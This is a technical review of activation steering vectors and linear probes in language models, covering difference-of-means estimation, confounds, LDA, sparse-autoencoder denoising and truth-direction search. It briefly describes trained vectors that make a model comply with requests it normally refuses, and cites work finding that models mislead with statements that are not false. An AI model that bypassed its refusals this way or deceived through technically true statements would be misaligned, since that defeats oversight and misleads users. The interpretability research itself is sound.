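The post then describes a second vector, trained to produce the same average activations at layer 16 while staying perpendicular to the first. Each further vector had to match those activations and be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model's activations have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors shrank to nothing. Most of the vectors up to the 800s made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in other languages. Beyond about the 1,030th,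 most made the model either refuse or comply with a request it would normally refuse.

The author checked this numerically by comparing the steered model's next-token probabilities with those under the original vector. The KL divergence stayed close to zero for roughly the first 700 vectors. This comparison used a single prompt, although the author reports that the coding behaviour also appeared on others.

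Combining the vectors mostly failed. The average of the first two sometimes gave code and sometimes a refusal, the average of the first three made the model comply without writing code, and the average of the first 20 gave an ordinary refusal. This is informative, because a linear system would behave differently. If the layers in between acted as a fixed matrix $J$ on whatever was added, and every vector had the same effect $y$, then

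$$J\left(\frac{v_1 + \dots + v_n}{n}\right) = \frac{y + \dots + y}{n} = y,$$

and the average would work as well as any single vector. Averaging does shorten perpendicular vectors: the average of 20 of equal length has only $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of that length. But the equation holds regardless of length, so if the shortening caused the failure, the model must respond to these vectors in a non-linear way, for example only above a threshold.

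One explanation the author considered is that a model may store a common concept, such as coding, in several places so that it can use whichever direction interferes least with the other features in a text. The search found fewer equivalent directions for two rarer behaviours, speaking as an alien species and posing a science problem, which supports this explanation. However, the author doubted that a model would need 800 copies of any concept.

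Alternatively, the vectors may work by producing activations that never occur in normal use. They were much longer than the original vector, and the ones the author shortened to the original's length no longer produced code. But the search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors with the same effect might exist.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even a researcher who can read and change every activation at one layer cannot recover a unique steering vector from the model's behaviour, because large families of vectors have indistinguishable effects. A vector that makes a model write code therefore may not be the one the model uses when it writes code without steering.

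### One change of context, many movements

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measures how activations move when a model reads the same word in different contexts, whereas both lines of work discussed so far concern trained vectors. The study covers 23 base models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Base models have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

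They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: $w$.", and in five others that drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word $w$ and context $\tau$, they computed the displacement

$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0),$$

where $r$ is the activation at the word and $\tau_0$ is the neutral sentence. This is the difference within one contrast pair, and its average over all the words is a difference of means. If context acted as a fixed vector, every word would move by the same amount in the same direction.

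The words moved differently, and the main line of variation among their displacements accounted for only 7–15% of the variance. More concrete words moved in more consistent directions. In four of the models, the correlation between concreteness and deviation from the average direction ranged from −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

These differences were partly shared between models, so the variation around the average is not just noise. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between words' displacements in one model to predict the displacements of unseen words in another, and their predictions were significantly better than their baseline.

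The average direction still described much of the movement. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43–0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of about 38–50 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees apart. A displacement 50 degrees from the average direction has 64% of its length along that direction (cos 50° ≈ 0.64). Hu and colleagues therefore call steering with a single vector a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure.

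This challenge is milder than Hewitt's, because a direction can have the same meaning everywhere even if a change of context moves each word along a different mixture of directions. But when the mixtures differ, the average over many words may not describe what happens to any one of them, particularly an abstract one.

### Are averages more natural than trained vectors?

One reply to Hewitt is that gradient descent can find strange vectors that reveal little about the model's own concepts, whereas a difference of means comes from activations the model produced. According to Hewitt's summary, Africa's LessWrong post *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors* (2026) explains that we should expect differences of means to work partly because they come from real activations.

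Nina Panickssery, who led the work on CAA, suggested in a LessWrong comment that contrastive vectors may approximate natural features better than vectors trained on the same prompts, because contrastive vectors have fewer degrees of freedom. Training can adjust thousands of entries to improve the output. A contrastive vector is computed by subtraction, so nothing is left to adjust once the examples and the layer are fixed, and the method cannot be used to search for a vector with four different effects. Panickssery wanted to check for newer research on this.

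There is also a mathematical defence of averages. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) proves that the mean of the differences is the optimal vector for steering negative examples towards positive ones. A simple calculation shows why a result of this sort is plausible. If we want one vector $v$ that brings each negative activation $a_i^-$ as close as possible to its positive partner $a_i^+$, we can minimise

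$$\sum_i \lVert a_i^- + v - a_i^+ \rVert^2,$$

and the solution is the average of $a_i^+ - a_i^-$. But being close to the positive examples is not the same as isolating a concept. If all the positive examples are also longer, the best vector by this measure includes length.

Hewitt rejects the idea that averages or sparse autoencoder latents are more natural than trained vectors. He points out that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and that averages are themselves odd in spaces with many dimensions. For example, if each of an activation's 4,096 entries varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1, a typical activation lies about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ units from the average point, and almost no real activation is near it. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on naturalness to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes his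 counterexamples, and he thinks such a definition may exist.

His point about performance is weaker than his request for a definition. A trained vector could steer better because it uses combinations of features that never occur in ordinary text, so good steering is not evidence that the vector is natural. But computing a vector from real activations doesn't make it something the model uses, just as the average difference between two groups of people may not describe any actual person.

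The output vectors of a model's own neurons are better candidates for natural directions, because the model adds multiples of them to the residual stream during ordinary use. Shone and Dunlap moved these vectors to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They also estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods. This is evidence that at least some directions have a stable meaning, although moving a vector to another layer is a different test from changing its length, as Hewitt did.

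### How strongly models respond to different directions

Naturalness might be measurable. If a model stores more concepts than its activations have entries, each concept causes small disturbances along the directions of others. To compute reliably, the model should suppress these disturbances but respond to movement along the directions it uses. Earlier experiments found such suppression. A small push at an early layer often has little effect on later layers, but the effect rises quickly once the push passes a certain size.

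In preliminary work on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers have used this to compare difference-of-means directions with sparse autoencoder latents and random directions. They built the differences from 30 matched prompts on each side, for three contrasts: English and Mandarin, the programming languages Python and Haskell, and male and female. They then took ten new prompts from one side and moved their activations towards the other.

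They kept the length of each activation constant and turned it through an angle $\theta$:

$$a(\theta) = \lVert a \rVert \left(\cos\theta\; \hat a + \sin\theta\; \hat u\right),$$

where $\hat a$ is the activation's own direction and $\hat u$ is the part of the tested direction perpendicular to it, both with length 1. This separates the effect of direction from that of length. They made the change at the last token in an early layer (layer 2 in Gemma and Llama, layer 7 in Qwen) and measured how far it moved the activations in the second-to-last layer.

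The difference-of-means directions produced a response at much smaller angles than the autoencoder latents or random directions did. In most cases, the latents behaved much like random directions, even when the researchers chose latents that were active on the opposite side, such as Mandarin latents for an English prompt. The result held when they added vectors without fixing the length, measured the change in the model's predictions instead, or moved the intervention in Gemma to layer 8.

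The random directions make this a fairly demanding comparison because each was the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen web texts. The stronger response to the difference-of-means directions therefore cannot be explained just by their coming from real activations. But the difference-of-means directions had two other advantages. They were averages over matched prompts, and they pointed from the kind of text being tested towards a specific alternative.

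The internal response also seemed to affect what the model wrote. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% at an angle of around 20 degrees, close to the angle where the internal response peaked.

These experiments cover only three contrasts, each of which changes obvious features of the text. They provide little evidence about honesty or corrigibility, for which matched prompts are harder to write. They also do not settle the dispute with Hewitt, because they include no vectors trained by gradient descent. Mack and Turner's method searches for steering vectors with large downstream effects, so a strong response would not distinguish a vector computed by averaging from a trained one.

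The suppression is also non-linear. If a small push has almost no effect and a slightly larger one has a strong effect, the response is not proportional to the length of the push. A direction can therefore be important to a model even if the model's later layers do not follow the rule of intensity as scaling.

### Do ordinary difference vectors behave non-linearly?

Hewitt has shown that some directions have different effects at different lengths and in different combinations. His experiments do not establish that the difference vectors researchers normally use behave this way, because he found the pattern in vectors produced by training.

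For small enough steps, any smooth network responds almost linearly. If $f(a)$ is the model's output for activation $a$, then

$$f(a + \alpha v) \approx f(a) + \alpha J(a)\,v,$$

where the matrix $J(a)$ gives the slope of the output in each direction. Doubling a small $\alpha$ doubles the effect, and the effects of two small vectors add up. This holds for Hewitt's vectors as well as for averages. Two things limit its use in practice. The slope depends on $a$, so the same vector can have different effects on different inputs, and steering usually requires steps large enough to change the text visibly, where the approximation may fail.

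The CAA results for ordinary vectors are mixed. Adding and subtracting the coordination vector had opposite effects, as a fixed meaning would predict, but adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector both lowered the sycophancy score. A linear response can't do this. However, the drop when Panickssery and colleagues added the vector was only 0.07 over 50 questions, which is weak evidence of a real effect.

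Combining vectors also causes problems, though often because the vectors overlap, which is an entirely linear effect and also causes the antonym axes' side effects. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones of writing at layer 14 of a model. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding the vectors therefore weakens the first pair of tones and exaggerates the second.

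Some overlap is unavoidable when concepts outnumber dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be perpendicular, so steering one must affect at least one other. Even when they are spaced as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees, each has a component of −0.5 along each of the other two. These side effects can be predicted from the angles, unlike the sum in Hewitt's second experiment.

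The examples used to compute a direction can also make it a mixture. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports approximately linear directions for meaningful concepts, but notes that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may still include other factors that occur with the concept in those examples. Even if every concept in the model is linear, a difference of means could then resemble the mixed vectors in the invented examples above, whose main effect changes with the multiplier.

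To test for this, one would add an ordinary difference vector at many multipliers and score several behaviours each time, including ones the vector was not meant to affect. Testing only the intended behaviour at the multiplier that works best would miss both effects that Hewitt describes.

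## What subtraction cancels and what it leaves behind

The examples determine which directions go into a difference of means, and some simple algebra shows how much each one contributes.

### The confound formula

Suppose each activation is a sum of four parts:

$$a = s + y\,c + b\,k + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $c$ is the concept, with $y = 1$ in the positive set and $y = 0$ in the negative set. The vector $k$ is a confound, with $b = 1$ in examples that contain it and $b = 0$ in the others. The part $s$ covers everything that has the same average in both sets, such as the general features of English text, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages to zero. If the confound occurs in a share $p_+$ of the positive examples and $p_-$ of the negative ones, the two averages are

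$$\bar a_+ = \bar s + c + p_+ k, \qquad \bar a_- = \bar s + p_- k,$$

and the difference of means is

$$v = c + (p_+ - p_-)\,k.$$

Subtraction cancels the shared part completely, however large it is. Chris Wendler's note *Steering large language models* (2024) illustrates this with the example of switching a model's output from Russian to Chinese. The average activation over Russian text contains the Russian direction plus the average of everything else in the text. That average works as a steering vector on its own only if everything else averages to zero. Subtracting the Russian average from the Chinese one only requires everything else to have the same average in both languages.

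The confound cancels only if it is equally common in both sets. Suppose the concept vector $c$ has length 1, the confound vector $k$ has length 2, and the two are at right angles. If the confound occurs in 80% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones, then $v = c + 0.5k$. The two terms are equally long, so the cosine similarity between $v$ and $c$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Adding $v$ to an activation therefore adds equal amounts of the concept and the confound.

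The vector does even worse as a probe. Its dot product with $c$ is 1 and with $k$ is 2, so, leaving out the shared part and the noise, a text with only the concept scores 1 and a text with only the confound scores 2. The positive and negative sets average 2.6 and 0.6, so the threshold halfway between them is 1.6. Only texts with the confound score above it, which means the probe sorts texts purely by the confound. It still classifies 80% of the positive set and 70% of the negative set correctly.

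If a confound varies in degree, as text length does, its average amounts in the two sets replace $p_+$ and $p_-$. Each additional confound adds its own term. Ten perpendicular confounds of length 2, each only 10 percentage points more common in the positive set, would together reduce the cosine similarity with $c$ to 0.85.

### A planted confound

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this effect by deliberately introducing a confound. The experiment used ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark, with the example prompts sorted into five groups by topic. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The steering vector was the target concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means.

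With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The researchers then removed the known topic direction $u$, which has length 1, from the vector:

$$v' = v - u\,(u^{T}v).$$

The score recovered to 0.583, so the topic component had caused the damage. In the worked example above, the same operation would remove $0.5k$ and leave exactly $c$. If $c$ and $k$ were not perpendicular, it would also remove the part of $c$ that lies along $k$.

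This repair requires someone to know the confound. The paper's own method needs only examples of other concepts. For each concept it computes a scatter matrix $S$, the average of $xx^{T}$ over activations $x$ measured from the common centre. It then finds the leading eigenvectors of

$$S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar S_{\text{others}},$$

which are the directions along which the target's activations are large and those for the other concepts are small. The weight $r$ sets how strongly the method penalises variation in the other concepts. Keeping only the part of the steering vector that lies along these directions reduced its similarity with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. The method works because the topic also varied among the examples of other concepts. A confound that occurred only with the target would look like part of the target, and the filter would keep it.

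### Sampling noise

The formula describes averages over unlimited data. With $n$ examples per set and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, the difference of means also contains a random vector of length about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For 4,096 coordinates, 50 examples per set and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is $0.1 \times 64 \times 0.2 = 1.28$. So noise that is small in each coordinate adds up to a vector longer than the concept vector. The table continues the example and includes a set size of 290, the number of corrigibility questions Panickssery and colleagues used.

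| Examples per set | Length of noise | Cosine with $c$, no confound | Cosine with $c$, confound in 80% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 290 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

More data removes the noise, but the last column approaches 0.71 instead of 1 because the estimate converges on the wrong vector.

Noise and confounds also affect the vector differently. Noise spreads over all 4,096 coordinates, so in the first row its component along any particular direction is typically only 0.02. It mainly weakens the concept's contribution when a researcher rescales the vector to a fixed length before adding it. A confound is concentrated in one direction, to which the model may respond strongly.

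Small samples also create confounds by chance. Suppose half of the available texts are formal and a researcher draws 50 at random for each set. The shares of formal texts in the two sets will typically differ by about 10 percentage points. If the direction for formality has length 2, this difference adds a component of length 0.2, ten times the typical noise along one direction.

### Pairing and balancing

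Contrast pairs help with both problems. If both members of a pair contain the same question, the question's contribution cancels within the pair instead of only on average. Suppose differences between questions add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per coordinate, and other sources add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Fifty unrelated examples per set would then give noise of length 4.0, but fifty pairs would still give 1.28. Pairs also let a researcher check how well the individual differences agree in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this agreement predicts steering success.

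Subtracting paired examples can't cancel a property that changes with the concept within each pair. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, distinguishes whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Lu had models answer each question eight times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Subtracting one from the other removes the question, but the correct answer is usually also the one the model endorses, so the difference still mixes the two properties.

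To separate the two, Lu sorts the answers into four groups and models their activations as

$$a = o\,c + j\,k + o\,j\,m + \varepsilon,$$

where $o$ is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and $j$ is +1 for answers the model endorses and −1 for those it rejects. The vector $m$ allows for an interaction, meaning that endorsement may have a different effect on correct and incorrect answers. Comparing correct, endorsed answers with incorrect, rejected ones gives $2c + 2k$, which mixes the two properties. A balanced comparison holds the model's judgement fixed:

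$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{correct, endorsed}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect, endorsed}}) + (\mu_{\text{correct, rejected}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect, rejected}})\big] = 2c.$$

The first bracketed difference is $2c + 2m$ and the second is $2c - 2m$, so the interaction cancels too. The problem also arises in practice. In Lu's tests, the ordinary contrast often ranked answers by the model's judgement when that judgement was wrong.

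Lu's method balances one labelled confound, while Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, balance every property of the question and answer at once, without listing them. They append either "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and label the result by whether the appended word fits. Correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False" are positive, and the other two combinations are negative. The appended word alone gives no information about the label, and neither does length, since half of the long answers and half of the short answers end up in each class.

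Balancing gives every confound that belongs to the answer a gap of zero in the formula. It does the same to correctness, because each class is half correct and half wrong. The difference of means therefore measures only the interaction, a signal that the answer and the appended word agree.

The design improved generalisation. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. Probes trained on balanced labels outperformed those trained on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of six tests. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, which may account for some of the improvement.

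### When the concept and confound always occur together

Balancing requires examples of every combination of concept and confound. If every positive example contains the confound and no negative one does, the difference of means is $c + k$, and no analysis of the same data can separate the terms, because for any vector $w$, the pair $c + w$ and $k - w$ would produce the same activations. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more accurate. The researcher has to find or write examples in which one appears without the other, or use outside knowledge to tell the two directions apart.

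Rare exceptions make it possible to separate the concept from the confound, but the estimate is noisy. Suppose that in the worked example the confound occurs in 45 of 50 positive texts and 5 of 50 negative ones. The ordinary difference is then $c + 0.8k$, plus noise. The confound adds an error of 1.6 and the noise adds 1.28, for a total of about 2.05 because the two errors are nearly perpendicular. The balanced comparison removes the confound, but it relies heavily on the five positive texts without the confound and the five negative texts with it. Its noise therefore has length 2.1, which makes it about as inaccurate as the ordinary difference at this sample size. With ten times as much data, the balanced estimate would be off by about 0.7 and the ordinary one by about 1.65.

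### Why the best classifier need not point along the concept

The weights of a trained classifier can differ greatly from the concept's direction, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They wrote about brain recordings, but the argument applies to any set of measurements.

In the simplest example, one sensor measures a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor measures only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large as the first sensor's because it cancels the interference.

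Their second example uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects the difference of means for variation within the sets by multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of their covariance matrix. The average measurements are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the signal changes only the first number. The covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix},$$

and LDA gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The second measurement has twice the weight of the first although its average is the same in both conditions. Along (1, 0) the averages are 3 apart and the spread within each condition has a standard deviation of 1.01. Along (1, 2) the averages are still 3 apart but the standard deviation is only 0.65. The correlation with the correct label rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

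Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter because they extract a signal. They call the direction in which the signal changes the measurements a pattern. Multiplying the filter by the data's covariance matrix gives the pattern. With the matrix above, the filter (1, 2) becomes (0.42, 0), which correctly points along the first measurement. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that for LDA this conversion always gives back the difference of means. That difference is a pattern, which LDA's covariance correction turns into a filter, and the conversion reverses the correction.

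Steering seems to need a pattern because it adds a vector to activations, while detection needs a filter. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same argument for image networks. Classifiers trained to recognise a concept also responded to unrelated "distractor" signals, and patterns matched the true concept directions more closely. But a pattern describes everything that differs between the two sets, so in the worked example it is $c + 0.5k$, which includes the confound.

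### Comparing the estimators

A third way to find a direction is principal component analysis (PCA), which Zou and colleagues applied to the differences between paired activations. The table shows the cosine similarity between $c$ and the direction each of three estimators would find in the worked example with unlimited data. For PCA, the order of subtraction is random for each pair, and the confound occurs independently in the two members of a pair. In the last column, the confound is equally common in both sets but lies at 45 degrees to the concept.

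| Estimator | Confound in 80% and 30% | In 50% and 50% | In 100% and 0% | In 50% and 50%, at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| First principal component of differences | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| LDA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

LDA almost eliminates the confound in the first column. The correction gives little weight to directions that vary a lot within the sets, and the confound does because only some examples in each set contain it. The same tendency hurts in the last column, where the confound overlaps with the concept, because the filter has to tilt away from both to ignore the confound. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) constructed a case in which logistic regression, another common classifier, misses the direction of truth and the difference of means finds it. They used the plain difference as their direction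 and applied the covariance correction, which makes the method equivalent to LDA, only for classifying data with a known covariance.

PCA fails when something unrelated varies more than the concept. In the second column, the confound doesn't affect the averages, but the pairs differ in it so often that PCA returns only the confound. In the third column, the concept and the confound always occur together, so no estimator can separate them.

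Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, analyse an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector $v^*$. The difference of means recovers $v^*$ exactly. PCA on the differences fails if the negative activation is always subtracted from the positive one, because the differences are then identical and have no variance. PCA on the activations themselves finds the direction in which they vary most, which can be nearly perpendicular to $v^*$. The weight vector of a classifier trained by gradient descent starts out along $v^*$ but may drift away from it, and its length may be wrong even if its direction is right.

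They also compared the methods on Llama 2 7B Chat with seven behaviours, including corrigibility and refusal. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour, which a good vector should raise when added and lower when subtracted.

| Method | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 71% | 23% |
| Classifier | 56% | 33% |
| First principal component of differences | 53% | 42% |

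The difference of means did best for every behaviour in both directions. The classifier probably did worse partly because of its vector's length. For corrigibility, its vector had a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter, and the researchers tried multipliers only up to 3. But in free-text answers, the classifier's vector had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours. On corrigibility, it changed the rating by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the difference of means.

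Im and Li prove that the difference of means is optimal for moving negative examples to positive ones, but their proof does not cover examples that are already positive. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points across all seven behaviours, while adding the classifier's vector raised it slightly for all seven.

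### What covariance correction adds to detection

LDA has to estimate how every coordinate varies with every other one. For 4,096 coordinates that is about 8.4 million numbers, and with fewer examples than coordinates the matrix has no inverse. Researchers therefore often add a constant to its diagonal:

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

This multiplies the part of the difference along each main direction of $\Sigma$ by $1/(r+\lambda)$, where $r$ is the variance along that direction. If $\lambda$ is very large, all parts shrink equally and the result points along the plain difference of means. If $\lambda$ is small, directions with high variance contribute little to the result.

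Sadeghi and Becker used this formula to move gradually from one estimator to the other in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured detection as the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For truthfulness and sentiment, detection peaked at 0.96–0.98 with $\lambda$ near the average variance per coordinate, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means, as the distinction between filters and patterns would suggest.

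Bhandari and colleagues compared detection on their balanced labels, where the signal is weaker. Their training sets had at least 280 examples for every coordinate, so they could estimate the covariance matrix accurately, and adding a correction to it made almost no difference. The table reports the same measure of detection on validation questions from the training benchmark.

| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | LDA | Small neural network |
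|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The order is the same in all three models, but it did not always hold on new data. In Qwen, the difference of means scored 0.67 on both of the other question sets, better than LDA on both and the neural network on one. A correction that fits the variation in one dataset can be wrong for another. The neural network's lead on the training benchmark suggests that no single direction captures all the signal.

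### Do concepts lie where little else varies?

Subtraction would be safer if confounds and noise were concentrated in a few directions and concepts lay elsewhere. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report something like this in 17 models for 27 word-level concepts, including male and female, singular and plural, and country and capital.

Directions were ranked by how much the vectors a model uses to score each possible next word vary along them, rather than by how much activations vary. Concept vectors were computed as differences of means from final-layer activations. The directions that account for the first 93% of the variance contained only half of an average concept vector's squared length, while for random vectors, half lay within the first 76%. Concept vectors therefore lay more in low-variance directions than random vectors did. By this measure,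 the effect was absent in two small Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE.

Subtraction itself could explain why concepts appear mainly in low-variance directions. Two paired words may share large components along the high-variance directions, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's would cancel them. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder latents and with logistic regression, and found the same pattern. But the regression result is weak support, because the classifier weights in Qwen 2.5 3B scored close to random vectors (−0.185 versus −0.175) on a measure where lower values mean more weight on low-variance directions. The difference of means scored −0.272, so much of the effect may come from the subtraction, at least in this model.

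The researchers also split concept vectors into parts and steered with each. In Gemma 2 2B, steering strongly along the 10% of directions with the highest variance raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the 10% with the lowest variance. Two Llama models showed a similar gap, but Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not. In six of eight models, the high-variance directions also contained more information about parts of speech. Removing the high-variance part of a vector before steering may help in those models, although the researchers did not test abstract concepts such as honesty.

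### Cleaning vectors with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to remove unwanted components, since it splits activations into latents that researchers can keep or discard. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, apply it to the activations of both sets before computing the vector. This avoids the errors that Mayne and colleagues found when they ran a finished steering vector through an autoencoder. The method has three steps:

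1. Score each latent by how well it separates the two sets, dividing the gap between its average strengths by the sum of its variances: $|\bar z_+ - \bar z_-| / (\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)$.
2. Multiply the strengths of the highest-scoring latents by a factor between 10 and 100, leave the others unchanged, and convert the result back into activations.
3. Compute the difference of means, or train a linear probe, on these new activations.

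The vectors were tested on 50 prompts per concept in Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate is the share of outputs that show the desired behaviour with steering, minus the share that show it without steering.

| Concept | Difference of means | With autoencoder | Linear probe | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Myopic reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
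| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

All 12 rates improved, by an average of 7 percentage points for the difference of means and 9 for the probe. But a single prompt changes a rate by 2 points, so apart from political speech, the gains for the difference of means were one to three prompts each. For each concept, Zhao and colleagues also tried up to 35 combinations of the number of latents and the multiplier. If they chose the best combination on the same prompts, that choice alone could explain several of the smaller gains. Amplifying the low-scoring latents instead usually made steering worse, which is better evidence that those latents were mostly noise.

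The method scores a latent by how well it separates the examples, so a latent for a confound can also score well. In the worked example, such a latent would be active in 80% of one set and 30% of the other. It would score below a latent for the concept but well above latents that do not differ between the sets. If the confound always occurred with the concept, the two latents could score equally well. The procedure therefore reduces the noise term of the difference of means but may amplify the confound.

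*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) instead selects latents by written explanations of what they respond to. It subtracts those whose explanations look irrelevant and adds others whose explanations fit the concept:

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}.$$

The explanations add information that the two sets of examples do not contain, so this approach could in principle remove even a confound that always occurs with the concept. This can work only if the autoencoder has learned separate latents for the concept and the confound, and the explanations are accurate enough to distinguish them.

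## The search for a truth direction

Truth is a useful concept for testing difference-based methods because it has a natural opposite. A clear factual statement is either true or false, so researchers can write thousands of labelled examples. Researchers also look for a truth direction because it could show when a model's output contradicts what the model has learned. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead with statements that are not false, so a truth direction might not catch every deception.

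Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use a one-layer transformer to show one possible reason why a network that only predicts text would represent truth. In the model's training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so telling them apart helped it predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts, and its activations began to separate true statements from false ones along a line only much later.

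### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labelled statements learns to predict the labels, which record what people believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one version answered "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and one answered "No" ($x_i^-$), and record the activation $\phi$ at the last token of each. One of the two versions is true and the other is false, but they also differ more obviously in their last word. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the average $\mu$ of its own set:

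$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

The difference of means is now zero. This removes no information about truth if "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, because each set is then half true and half false. Suppose that changing "No" to "Yes" shifts the activation by $2e$, and that changing a false answer to a true one shifts it by $2c$. The difference within a pair is $2e + 2c$ when "Yes" is correct and $2e - 2c$ when "No" is correct. Normalisation removes $2e$ and leaves $+2c$ or $-2c$, so the differences now vary only with which answer is true.

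The next step is to train a probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by always giving 0.5 to both, so the second term penalizes low confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which is 0.85 in the first example.

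The loss does not determine which side of the direction corresponds to true statements. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under both assignments and kept the higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

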